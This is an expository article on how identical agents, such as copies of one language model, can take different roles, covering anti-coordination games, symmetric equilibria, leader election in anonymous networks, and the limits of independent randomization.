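# How identical agents can take different roles: symmetry, randomization and labels

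## When doing the same thing is the wrong thing

Identical agents, or copies, run the same decision procedure. Given the same input, they make the same choice, or at least choose with the same probabilities. Two robots with the same software are copies in this sense, and so are two instances of one language model. Being identical helps when copies have to match each other without talking, because each can predict the other's choice by working out its own. It hurts when they need different roles, such as when one must go ahead while the other waits.

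How identical agents take different roles is a question in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several parties' choices. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied the best strategies for players who have the same preferences, meet repeatedly and must settle on one of several solutions. The question now matters in practice because people run many copies of one language model at once. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had thirteen models play against copies of themselves. Several of the smaller models came close to the worst possible score in games that reward differing, but did respectably in games that reward matching.

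### Two taxis and two groups of passengers

A small example comes from *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues. Two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, serve a town where one group needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. Each taxi picks a group without communicating with the other taxi. If they pick different groups, both groups get a ride and the total payoff is 2. If they pick the same one, only that group gets a ride and the total payoff is 1.

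| | Mobile: home | Mobile: work |
|---|---|---|
| Auto: home | 1 | 2 |
| Auto: work | 2 | 1 |

This is a payoff table. It specifies the three parts of a game in the technical sense: the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff for every combination of actions. Each cell needs only one number because the taxis are a team and share the result, which game theorists call a common payoff.

Now let both groups grow so large that each needs both taxis. A lone taxi achieves nothing, and the table becomes this:

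| | Mobile: home | Mobile: work |
|---|---|---|
| Auto: home | 1 | 0 |
| Auto: work | 0 | 1 |

The second table is a matching game, in which the players do well by choosing the same action. (Textbooks usually call this a "coordination game", though choosing different actions takes coordination too.) The first table is an anti-coordination game, in which the players do well by choosing different actions or roles.

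Suppose Auto knows that Mobile is a copy with exactly the same information, and that neither has any source of randomness. Auto can then infer that Mobile will reach the same conclusion it does. With the large groups, this is enough to coordinate them, because Auto can pick either group and Mobile will pick the same one. It doesn't help with the ordinary groups, where they need to choose differently. If Auto first decides on home and then switches to work, Mobile does the same. No deterministic procedure, however clever, would lead them to different choices.

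In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) treat an algorithm as a rule that turns an input into a probability for each action. They define the agreement rate of two players as the chance that their independent choices match. If two copies get the same input and each chooses action i with probability pᵢ, their agreement rate is Σpᵢ². In a matching game that pays each player 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, each player's expected payoff equals the agreement rate. In the corresponding anti-coordination game, which pays 1 if the choices differ and 0 otherwise, it equals one minus the agreement rate. A deterministic algorithm puts probability 1 on a single action, so its copies always agree, which gives them the highest possible payoff in the matching game and the lowest possible in the anti-coordination game.

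This difficulty comes from the players being alike, not from the anti-coordination game itself. For players with nothing in common, anti-coordination is often easier than coordination. A player who picks one of ten cities at random matches the partner one time in ten and avoids the partner nine times in ten, whatever the partner does. With only two options, as in the taxi game, both chances are one half.

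Ballestero and colleagues also tested the contrast on 301 people and 16 language models. They asked for answers on twelve topics, such as the name of a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. They rewarded a subject for giving the same answer as a partner, a different answer, or any valid answer. People had other people as partners. The model figures below come from pairing each model with independent runs of itself.

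| Reward for | Agreement rate, people | Agreement rate, models |
|---|---|---|
| any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| the same answer | 31% | 72% |
| a different answer | 4% | 27% |

The incentive to differ reduced the models' agreement from 58% to 27%, but they still chose the same city far more often than people did. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so these copies weren't deterministic, and they differed about three times in four. But they could choose from cities all over the world, while the taxis have only two groups.

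### Strategies and equilibria

A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "go to the home group". A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over the available choices, such as "home with probability 0.3, work with probability 0.7", from which the player then draws at random. When players mix, their payoffs become averages. If Auto goes to the work group with probability p and Mobile does so with probability q, independently, the expected total in the original taxi game is

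1 + p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

that is, 1 for the group that always gets a ride plus the probability that the taxis split up.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes it as a combination in which nobody regrets their choice after learning how the others chose. In the original taxi game, "Auto home, Mobile work" and "Auto work, Mobile home" are both equilibria. "Both home" isn't, because either taxi could raise the total from 1 to 2 by switching while the other stayed put.

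Both of these equilibria are asymmetric, because the players follow different strategies, whereas in a symmetric equilibrium they all follow the same one. The original taxi game has just one symmetric equilibrium, in which each taxi tosses a fair coin. Setting q to one half in the formula gives 1.5 whatever p is, so Auto can't improve on its own coin toss while Mobile is tossing too. Tossing coins therefore helps, but it brings less than the 2 that a reliable split would. With the large groups, "both home" and "both work" are symmetric equilibria and also the best outcomes, and copies can reach them by acting alike, as they do anyway.

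No player would want to leave an asymmetric equilibrium of the original game, but that doesn't solve the game, because the definition of an equilibrium doesn't specify how the players reach one. Bhaskar (1997) points out in *Breaking the Symmetry* that any argument for one of the two asymmetric equilibria supports the other equally well. Any reason Auto might have for going home becomes a reason for Mobile to go home when the names are swapped.

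A further problem for copies is that the test for an equilibrium changes one player's choice while keeping the other's fixed, and a copy cannot count on that. When two taxis are at "both home", each sees that it would do better if it alone switched, so both switch and end up at "both work".

### When the players disagree about the roles

The taxis have the same goal, but many games mix shared and opposed interests. Lewis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, places games on a spectrum from pure coordination, where everyone's payoffs agree, to pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Two standard games lie between these extremes, so each cell of their payoff tables needs two numbers, with the row player's payoff first.

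In the game called battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a boxing match and the other prefers the ballet. If the available actions are "boxing" and "ballet", this looks like a matching game. Bhaskar writes it in a form that puts both players in the same position, and in that form the choice is whether to insist on one's own favourite or to give way:

| | Second player insists | Second player gives way |
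|---|---|---|
| First player insists | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| First player gives way | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The players end up alone whether both insist on their own favourite event or both give way and go to the other's, and these outcomes are equally bad in the table. As with the taxis, they succeed only by choosing differently. But here one role is better than the other, so both players want it. This makes things worse for copies, because whatever inclines one to insist inclines the other too.

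In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must swerve or keep going. If only one swerves, that driver loses face.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

In chicken, the pure equilibria again have the players doing different things, but the two ways of doing the same thing have very different payoffs. Two taxis at the home group are no worse off than two at the work group, and a couple who both insist fare as badly as a couple who both give way. In chicken, two drivers who both swerve merely draw, while two who both go straight crash. Copies who can count on choosing alike therefore have a tolerable option, which is to both swerve. With these numbers the total payoff is 0, the same as if only one had swerved. Both swerving isn't a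 Nash equilibrium, since either driver alone would do better to go straight. How tolerable it is depends heavily on the exact payoffs. On a single-lane bridge, two polite drivers may sit waiting for each other indefinitely, so mutual yielding is worse there and the case is more like the taxis.

Failing to differ may also do little harm. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI agents to screen the same pool of applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can focus on CVs or on letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different sources, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive. If they read the same source, they make the same mistakes about the same people, and the share drops to 69%.

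### A dropped call and a narrow corridor

Two people are talking on the telephone when the line goes dead. They will be reconnected only if one calls back while the other waits, so the good outcomes require different actions. Lewis points out that the actions can be described differently, which at first seems to remove the problem. Each person could choose between "call back if and only if I made the original call" and "call back if and only if I didn't". The good outcomes are then the ones where both choose the same action, which makes this a matching game. Lewis concludes that the difference between equilibria of sameness and equilibria of difference is "spurious", because it depends on how one describes the actions.

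This seems right as a remark about equilibria, but it doesn't help the taxis. Two people on the telephone can follow the rule "call back if I made the original call" because they both know who made the call, and that fact distinguishes them. Auto and Mobile have no such fact to put into a rule, so they can't use the redescription. Bhaskar makes a related move, exchanging the names of one player's two actions so that an anti-coordination table becomes a matching table, and observes that the players are no better able to choose between the equilibria than before. Renaming would help copies only if it corresponded to a real difference between them. If a mechanic had wired Mobile backwards, so that the command "home" sent it to work, the wiring would be such a difference, and the same command would send the two taxis to different places.

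Even with a usable fact, the callers need to agree on a rule for using it. According to Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention*, people in Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, expected the original caller to redial. The opposite rule would have worked as well. Lewis calls a rule like this, one of several that would work, a convention. Copies can agree on a rule more easily than strangers can, because choosing the same rule is a matching problem.

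When two people walking towards each other in a corridor both step to their own right, they pass, because their right-hand sides are opposite sides of the corridor. If one steps right and the other steps left, they land on the same side, which is how Euronews (2018) describes the start of the familiar dance. So the first step is a matching game when each person thinks in terms of their own left and right, but an anti-coordination game when they think in terms of the two walls. Perfect copies who both had the habit of stepping right would never collide. A custom of keeping to one side would also keep strangers from colliding. *Game theory and pavement etiquette* (2014), a blog post that models the encounter as a game with two options for each walker, discusses the complaint that Britain has no such custom.

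Once the two are in each other's way, one must move over while the other stays. If both stay or both move over, they are still stuck. This is the taxi table again, with "stay" and "move" in place of "home" and "work". Being alike is a problem here because it leads them to make the same choice. In Pursuit's *The I'm-trying-to-get-around-you dance explained*, a Dr Horvath attributes the back-and-forth to two people accidentally running the same program in their heads, and says "you can run it all day until somebody breaks the program".

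The taxis can reliably make different choices only if something differs between them. The difference can come from chance, if each taxi tosses its own coin and the coins land differently. It can also come from labels, which are names, numbers or other marks that distinguish the taxis without changing any payoff, as long as both taxis follow the same rule about which label goes where. Or the taxis' circumstances may already differ. In a version of the game from Emmons and colleagues, Auto has a permit only for the work entrance and Mobile only for the home entrance, so one way of splitting up is worth 2 and the reverse is worth 0, which leaves no tie to break.

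## Why identical agents with identical information cannot split up

If Auto and Mobile both run the same deterministic procedure f on the same input x, both choose f(x). So they can't split up if each chooses once without communicating, and they still can't if they talk first or play many times.

### Exchanging messages

Exchanging messages before choosing does not by itself let the taxis split up. Suppose they talk in rounds, with both messages sent at the same time. Auto sends "I'll take the home group, you take the work group". Mobile is in the same position, so it sends the same words. The two proposals conflict, and if the taxis share a rule such as "give way when proposals clash", both give way.

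Talking for longer does not help the taxis choose differently, which can be proved by induction over the rounds. A taxi's state is everything it remembers. Its state determines the message it sends, and its state and the message it receives determine its next state. The taxis start in the same state. If they are in the same state after some round, they send and receive the same message in the next round, so they end that round in the same state too. They are therefore still in the same state when they stop talking, and they make the same choice.

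Computer scientists know this argument from leader election, in which the processors in a network must give exactly one of themselves the role of coordinator. Dana Angluin studied this problem in 1980 for networks whose processors have no names. She asked how much a processor has to know about itself, the other processors and the connections between them before the network can do anything useful. Kranakis (1996), in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, calls Angluin's study the first serious work on such networks.

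The standard example is a ring of processors, each of which can talk only to its two neighbours. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the proof for processors that run the same program in step with each other. They all start in the same state. If they are all in the same state after some round, they all send and receive the same messages in the next round and move to the same new state. So if one processor ever declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round.

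An election can fail even if the processors aren't all alike. The general lemma in the *Notes* puts two processors in the same class if they run the same program and their neighbours match up class by class. If the members of each class start in the same state and all the processors act in step, the members of each class stay in the same state as each other. When every class has at least two members, no processor can become the only leader. This doesn't apply to a row of three processors, because the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each. In a row of four, the two middle processors are alike unless they can tell left from right.

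*Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, by Itai and Rodeh, describes Angluin's own argument, which uses a ring of four processors in which opposite processors are always in the same state. This version doesn't need all the processors to act at once. If one processor acts and then the opposite one does, the second does exactly what the first did, because they aren't neighbours and nothing the second can see has changed. If the processors keep taking turns in this way, whenever one declares itself leader, the opposite one soon does too.

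Boldi, Shammah and colleagues generalize Angluin's result in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*. An election fails in any network that wraps evenly around a smaller one, so that each processor's surroundings look the same as they would in the smaller network. For example, a ring of six wraps twice around a ring of three, so opposite processors correspond to the same processor in the smaller ring. An election also fails in every other ring whose length isn't a prime number, for the same reason.

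### Interchangeable players

Game theory reaches the same conclusion from the payoffs, without following anybody's program. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, and a permutation of the players is a way of reassigning their positions, such as swapping Auto and Mobile. Emmons and colleagues call a permutation ρ a symmetry of the game if permuting the strategies permutes the payoffs in the same way. Write U(i; s₁, …, sₙ) for player i's expected payoff when the players follow strategies s₁ to sₙ. The condition is then

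U(ρ(i); s₁, …, sₙ) = U(i; sρ(1), …, sρ(n)) for every player i and every strategy profile.

The taxis share one payoff, so swapping them is a symmetry exactly when "Auto home, Mobile work" is worth as much as "Auto work, Mobile home". Both are worth 2 in the original game, so the swap is a symmetry there. It isn't in the version with permits, where one is worth 2 and the other 0. A game has player symmetry if swapping players leaves the payoffs unchanged.

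A player's orbit is the set of players whose positions it can take through symmetries of the game. Orbits divide the players into groups of interchangeable players. If a bus with different abilities joined the two taxis, Auto and Mobile would form one orbit and the bus would form another. Players can share an orbit even if some rearrangements matter to them. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, compares one such game to three players sitting in a circle. Each player doesn't mind if everyone moves round by one seat, but does mind if their two opponents trade places. Repeating the one-seat move can bring any player to any seat, so all three are in one orbit.

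A strategy profile is symmetric if all players in the same orbit follow the same strategy. In the taxi game, Auto and Mobile then go to the work group with the same probability. Either of the two good outcomes is guaranteed only if one taxi goes there with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, so no symmetric profile guarantees either of them.

These ideas also apply to longer tasks in which agents see only part of what is going on. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, use orbits to sort agents into types. Two agents are of the same type if exchanging them, along with their actions and observations, would not change the score of any set of policies. Members of a team can share a reward and still be of different types.

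Copies play symmetrically because they run the same software. Game theorists have also required symmetric play of players who are rational but not necessarily copies. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed a theory of how to select one equilibrium out of several, included a requirement they called symmetry invariance. As Bhaskar reports it, the selected equilibrium must stay the same when the players or their strategies are renamed. Swapping the taxis' names turns "Auto home, Mobile work" into "Auto work, Mobile home", so the requirement rules out both good outcomes of the taxi game. The only equilibrium left is the one in which each taxi tosses a fair coin.

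The two lines of reasoning reach much the same conclusion. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see no sharp distinction between symmetric agents who respect the game's symmetries and multiple copies of one agent. They add a third case, a single agent that faces the same decision several times without remembering the earlier times.

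### Renaming players and renaming actions

Symmetry invariance covers the names of actions as well as those of players, and here it asks for more than copies have to satisfy. Suppose everyone starts calling the home group "work" and the work group "home". The payoff table stays the same, because nothing in the payoffs tells the two groups apart. This is action symmetry, and it is present both in the original taxi game and in the version with large groups, where the taxis need to match. The two kinds of renaming affect different outcomes:

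| Outcome | After swapping the taxis | After swapping the groups' names |
|---|---|---|
| Auto home, Mobile work | Auto work, Mobile home | Auto work, Mobile home |
| both home | both home | both work |
| each tosses a fair coin | no change | no change |

"Both home" is a good outcome when the groups are large, but it also fails the test, though only because of the groups' names. Copies match automatically, so full symmetry invariance can't be right for them when it makes matching look as hopeless as splitting up.

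Copies share names for their actions, so f can treat "home" and "work" differently. For example, the programmer could have written f to choose whichever group comes first in the alphabet. If f outputs "home", both taxis go home. Copies can therefore ignore action symmetry, but they can't ignore player symmetry in the same way, because a taxi that doesn't know whether it is Auto can't use a rule like "Auto goes home". *Hidden symmetries and focal points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2013) formally describes what a game's presentation adds to its payoffs as a symmetry structure, which has to be consistent with those payoffs.

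Players can score much less when they don't share names for their options. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, two players each pick a colour and score only if they pick the same one. Yellow, blue and green are worth 12 points and red is worth 10. If the players have no way to tell the three better colours apart, they can only choose among them at random, which earns 4 points on average. They do better by both picking red, which earns 10. Without red, 4 is the best average they can get in a single round. Two copies that share names for the colours could both pick yellow and get 12.

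### With two actions, matching and splitting are the same game

Put two people in separate rooms, each with a pair of unmarked buttons. Each button in one room wins with exactly one of the buttons in the other. An observer calls the buttons A and B and writes down the payoffs:

| | Second room: A | Second room: B |
|---|---|---|
| First room: A | 0 | 1 |
| First room: B | 1 | 0 |

This looks like an anti-coordination game. Now the observer changes one thing, and calls the second room's A "B" and its B "A":

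| | Second room: A | Second room: B |
|---|---|---|
| First room: A | 1 | 0 |
| First room: B | 0 | 1 |

In Bhaskar's relabelling argument, swapping the names of one player's two actions makes a game of choosing different actions look like a matching game, although the game itself has not changed. If the players share no names for the actions, there is no fact about whether they need to do "the same thing" or "different things". They have an even chance of winning on their first try, however an outsider describes the game.

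Bhaskar concludes that requiring an equilibrium to be symmetric is necessary but not sufficient. The second table has two symmetric equilibria in pure strategies, "both A" and "both B", but the players have no way of choosing between them. The renaming can also be undone, which turns both into asymmetric equilibria again.

If the buttons carry marks that both robots can read, two identical robots can both press A. They then always win if they need to match and always lose if they need to differ. If someone shuffled the marks separately in each room, the robots would win half the time in either game, which is worse for matching but better for splitting up.

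Whether a game counts as symmetric depends on the definition of symmetry. Ham points out that a test that only permutes players can miss a game's symmetry if one player's actions have been renamed. Such a test also misses some fair games whatever names the actions have. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Because the players want opposite things, swapping them changes the game however the actions are named. But swapping the players and also turning over one player's coin leaves the game as it was. Tewolde and colleagues trace the broader definition, which lets players and actions be renamed together, to John Nash, and the narrower one to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

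Matching and splitting are equivalent only when each agent has two actions. With three actions each, the payoff table has nine cells. A matching game has three winning cells, one in each row, while an anti-coordination game has six, two in each row. Renaming the actions moves the winning cells but doesn't change how many there are, so it can't turn one game into the other.

| Actions per player | Winning cells, matching | Winning cells, splitting | Chance of matching at random | Chance of splitting at random |
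|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 1/10 | 9/10 |

The extra actions do nothing for deterministic copies with shared names, who still land on the same action every time.

### Playing again and again

Repetition doesn't help deterministic players either. Leshno and Sudan (2013), in *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination*, imagine two business travellers who are often in the same city for work. Each city has two equally good restaurants, and the travellers want to choose the same one. They choose separately, and afterwards each learns where the other went. Each knows only a set O of strategies that the other might be using. A strategy is universal for O if, against any strategy in O, the travellers choose different restaurants only a finite number of times.

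The set O mustn't contain a hidden agreement about names. If O held only the strategy "always choose restaurant 0", two travellers using it would match from the first evening, but only because something had already singled out restaurant 0. So Leshno and Sudan require O to be label neutral, meaning that for every strategy S in O, O also contains the mirror image of S, which does what S would do if the restaurants' names were swapped. They prove that no deterministic strategy that is universal for such a set can belong to it.

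Suppose S plays against its mirror image, a copy of S that swaps the restaurants' names. On the first evening they choose opposite restaurants. Each then sees the same history as the other, but with the names swapped, so they choose opposite restaurants on the second evening and every evening after that. If a universal strategy belonged to O, its mirror image would too, and the pair would never match. This is the taxis' problem in the form of a matching game, with both travellers choosing the same word each evening but using it for different restaurants.

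The result changes if the travellers already have different roles, such as when one keeps a fixed strategy while the other tries to learn it. Leshno and Sudan show that the learner can succeed if it can list the possible strategies and each has some reply that could match it, whatever has happened so far. The learner works through the list and drops each guess after too many misses. When both try to learn, the strategy each is trying to learn keeps changing. Deciding who learns and who keeps a fixed strategy is itself a problem of taking different roles, so the travellers need some initial difference before they can use this method.

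### What the proof assumes

The impossibility proof assumes equal inputs, equal timing and no independent randomness. Robots rarely have equal inputs. Two robot taxis can't stand in the same spot, so a rule like "take the nearest group" can send them to different places even though they run the same program. Software agents can come much closer to having equal inputs. Emmons and colleagues expect that customer-service chatbots, or machines in a computing cluster, may start from identical conditions.

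Even when there is a difference between the agents, they have to be able to detect it. Boldi and colleagues give an example of a network in which one processor's position is unique, yet no deterministic procedure can elect a leader. An outsider with a map could identify that processor, but the processors themselves can use only their neighbours' messages. If the processors have identification numbers, they can elect the one with the highest.

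Timing can also make identical agents differ. Two connected processors that act in step can't elect a leader, but if only one acts at a time, they can by following the rule "claim the lead unless the other has already claimed it". The schedule breaks the symmetry by providing the first fact known to both processors that tells them apart. Boldi and colleagues remark that if processors run at random speeds in continuous time, the probability that two events happen at exactly the same time is zero. Perfect lockstep is therefore a strong assumption, though Angluin's ring of four shows that taking turns isn't always enough to break the symmetry.

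Pelc and Yadav (2018), in *Using Time to Break Symmetry*, worked out how much of a head start two identical agents need to meet in a network. In their simplest case, the agents stand at opposite ends of a corridor, and each can stay or cross in each round. If both stay, they remain apart, and if both cross, they pass each other without noticing. They meet only if one crosses while the other stays, so identical agents that start together never meet. But if both follow the rule "cross in every round" and one starts three rounds before the other, the earlier agent has crossed three times and is at the later agent's end when the later agent appears.

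A delay of two rounds would defeat that rule, but Pelc and Yadav also give a single procedure that works whenever a meeting is possible. If the agents' starting points look alike, whether they can meet depends on how close together they could get by following the same directions. They can meet if the delay, in rounds, is at least that distance, and not otherwise. Once they have met, they can compare their routes and use the difference to choose a leader.

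Randomness helps only if it is independent for each agent. Copies that start the same random-number generator from the same seed get the same numbers, and a coin flip they all see is one more input they share. Itai and Rodeh therefore give each processor its own source of random numbers. Processors in a ring whose size they know can then elect a leader in a finite time on average, although a run could in principle go on forever. Leshno and Sudan also find that their negative result reverses once players may randomize.

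Randomness can't guarantee a leader by a fixed deadline. The *Notes* derive this from the deterministic case. Suppose a procedure always produced a single leader within a hundred rounds, however the coins fell. It would have to succeed even when every processor got the same sequence of flips. With the flips fixed that way, the procedure would be deterministic, and the induction over rounds has already ruled out deterministic procedures.

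Sometimes the chance of success also has an upper limit. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) studies networks in which processors can count the messages they receive but can't read them. In such a network with a property called edge symmetry, no randomized procedure that is sure to finish can elect a leader with a probability above one half. Two taxis that each toss one fair coin also have a one-half chance of splitting up.

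## What one independent random choice can achieve

Suppose each taxi has its own coin and a programmer can bias the coins. Because the taxis are copies, both coins have the same bias. If each taxi goes to the work group with probability p, the earlier formula for the expected total becomes

1 + 2p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 1/2. So the best that identical taxis can do in one round without communicating is to each flip a fair coin, which averages 1.5, compared with 2 for a guaranteed split.

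When both groups are large and need both taxis, a fair coin is the worst choice. The expected total is then p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest, at 0.5, when p = 1/2. Emmons and colleagues point out that tossing fair coins is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium here too. Finding the best strategy for copies therefore requires comparing the results when both follow the same strategy.

The best probabilities are sometimes unequal. In another of their examples, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, with a group of guests at each corner. Each butler holds either food or drink, and guests can reach the butler at their own corner and the two at the neighbouring corners. A group is worth 0 if it can't get a drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 2 if it can get both. If every butler holds drink with probability p, a group is worth 2 − 2(1 − p)³ − p³ on average. The best p is about 0.59, which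 gives an average of 1.66 per group. It is above one half because a group loses more value without drink than without food. If food and drink alternated around the square, every group would be worth 2.

### Many agents and many targets

With more than two agents, a perfect split soon becomes unlikely. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, consider N agents who each pick one of K targets at the same moment, where K is at least N. The agents don't communicate, and they all draw independently from the same probabilities p₁, …, p_K. For two such agents, the agreement rate Σpₖ² is smallest when all targets are equally likely. It is then 1/K, so two agents differ with probability at most 1 − 1/K. For N agents the highest possible chance that all of them differ is

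(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Each factor is the probability that one agent misses the targets already chosen by the agents before it. The second agent has to miss one target, the third has to miss two, and so on, as in the puzzle about whether any two people in a room share a birthday.

To show that no uneven distribution does better, Yuan and colleagues start with the chance that the agents choose one particular set of N different targets. There are N! ways to assign those targets to the agents, so this chance is N! times the product of the targets' probabilities. Summing over all sets of N targets gives the chance that all the agents choose different targets. By Maclaurin's inequality, that sum is largest when all the probabilities are equal.

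| Agents | Targets | Highest chance that all differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 8 | 21% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 69 | 50% |

The limit depends only on the two numbers, so it applies to any language model, any shared prompt and any temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), as long as the agents' inputs are the same. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, found the same limit with trained neural networks. Their agents earned a reward only if they all chose different actions. When the agents shared one network and nothing distinguished them, they succeeded about 50% of the time with two agents and two actions, and about 22% of the time with three agents and three actions.

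Small chances of failure also add up over a longer task. Suppose two agents have to clear eight targets, and a target counts only if exactly one agent picks it. They need at least four steps, with 8, 6, 4 and 2 targets left at the start of each. Even if they adjust their probabilities every time, the chance of four perfect steps in a row is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

Most of the loss occurs near the end, when two targets are left and the agents face the taxi game again. Agents with steps to spare can try again after a collision, which changes the results considerably.

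These figures are for perfect splits only, but partial splits also have value in many problems, as in the taxi game. If N agents each choose one of N tasks with equal probability, a given task gets no agent with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. On average, the agents therefore cover 75% of the tasks when there are two, 65% when there are ten, and never less than 63% however many there are. Ten agents will usually get six or seven of ten tasks done, though they will almost never divide them perfectly.

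Choosing evenly works poorly if the agents need to choose the same target, so they must know which kind of game they are in before they set their probabilities.

### Exactly one volunteer

Some jobs need one agent and go wrong if two attempt them. If n agents each act with probability p, the chance that exactly one acts is

n p (1 − p)^(n−1),

because any of the n could be the one, and the other n − 1 must all hold back. As p rises from zero, this chance grows until p reaches 1/n and shrinks after that. At p = 1/n it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is 1/2 for two agents, 0.44 for three and 0.39 for ten. It never falls below 1/e, or about 0.37. So finding a single volunteer hardly gets harder as the group grows, whereas giving every agent a different job quickly becomes hopeless.

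Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, tells a story to which this formula applies. An oil trillionaire called Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets a billion dollars, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The twenty don't know who the others are, may not try to find out, and may not share the prize.

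If all twenty players reason alike and reach a definite answer, either they all send a telegram or none do, and nobody wins. Hofstadter recommends that each player roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. The chance that exactly one player sends a telegram, and so wins, is then 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. The chance of no telegrams is about 0.36, and the chance of two or more is about 0.26. Each player has just under a 2% chance of winning the billion dollars.

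Many people object that a player with a bad roll has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that a player who would do that never really decided to abide by the die. For players who doubt their willpower, the story could include a button that rolls the die and immediately sends the telegram only if the roll is good. Hofstadter's reply is stronger for copies than for twenty strangers, because if one copy ignores a bad roll, the other nineteen do too, and twenty telegrams arrive.

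Even so, following the die isn't a Nash equilibrium. If the other nineteen abide by their rolls, a player with a bad roll wins with probability 0.38 by cheating and with probability 0 by holding back. The temptation to cheat comes from wanting to be the winner, and it disappears if the twenty are a team and don't care which of them collects. If a player with a bad roll sends a telegram, the team wins when none of the other nineteen sends one, which has probability 0.95¹⁹. If the player holds back, the team wins when exactly one of the nineteen sends one. That has probability 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸, which also equals 0.95¹⁹, so cheating doesn't improve the team's chances.

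The best probability of entering also depends on how much extra entries reduce the prize. Hofstadter offered the readers of *Scientific American* a real lottery with a prize of a million dollars divided by the number of entries, so extra entries shrank the prize without cancelling it. Guessing that 10,000 readers would think about it seriously, Hofstadter calculated that each should enter with a chance of one in 6,667, higher than the one in 10,000 given by the Platonia rule. That would have left a 22% chance of no entries and an average prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people entered. Each could claim any number of entries on a single postcard, and some claimed so many that the prize shrank to practically nothing.

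### Why no agent can improve on the best mixture alone

The team's indifference to cheating is an instance of a general theorem. Emmons and colleagues prove that in any game with a common payoff, a locally optimal symmetric strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium. "Locally optimal" means that the payoff doesn't rise if all interchangeable players make the same small change to their probabilities. The theorem implies that no player can then gain by switching alone to any other strategy, even a very different one.

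The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a symmetric strategy is locally optimal, but one player could raise the payoff by switching alone to some action. Now let that player and every player interchangeable with it switch to the action with a tiny probability ε, and otherwise play as before. If there are m such players, the chance that exactly one switches is about mε, while the chance that two or more switch is of order ε², which is far smaller when ε is small. Several players switching at once might be disastrous, but a small enough ε makes that too rare to outweigh the gain from single switches. This small symmetric change therefore raises the expected payoff, so the original strategy wasn't locally optimal.

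If both taxis go to work with probability 0.3, the expected total is 1.42. If Auto alone switched to always going to work, the expected total would rise by 0.28 to 1.7. If each taxi instead switched to "always work" with probability 0.01, the chance that exactly one switches would be about 0.02, so the gain should be about 0.02 × 0.28, or 0.0056. The exact gain is 0.0055, and the shortfall comes from the one case in 10,000 where both switch.

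Developers often train a team of agents by adjusting one set of parameters that all the agents share. The theorem implies that if this training reaches a local optimum, they can't improve the team by training just one agent further and would have to change at least two.

The argument relies on the common payoff, which makes one player's gain everybody's gain. In the original Platonia story, a cheat gains at the others' expense, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem still nearly holds when payoffs differ slightly. If every player's payoff is within ε of a common payoff, no player can gain more than 2ε by switching alone.

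### Joint changes that would still help

If two taxis each toss a fair coin, neither can raise the expected total by changing its own probabilities alone, but they can raise it together by changing them in opposite directions. If Auto went to work with probability 0.6 and Mobile with probability 0.4, the expected total would rise from 1.5 to 1.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in games with certain ties between payoffs, some small asymmetric change improves a locally optimal symmetric strategy if and only if that strategy is random.

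Copies can't make such a change by themselves, since they would first need to decide which one goes up and which goes down. But the result means that random optima are fragile if somebody modifies the agents separately. Suppose each taxi's owner comes to value the home group very slightly more. As long as the other taxi tosses a coin, each taxi now does best by always going home. If both owners reprogram their taxis to do this, the total falls from 1.5 to about 1.

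To see how common this is, Emmons and colleagues ran two learning methods on randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. One was a standard local search, and the other imitated evolution by making actions with above-average payoffs more frequent. They made twenty attempts at each game and kept the best strategy found. That strategy was random in 36% to 60% of the games with arbitrary payoffs, depending on the game's size. It was never random in games where the best outcomes always had everyone choosing the same action.

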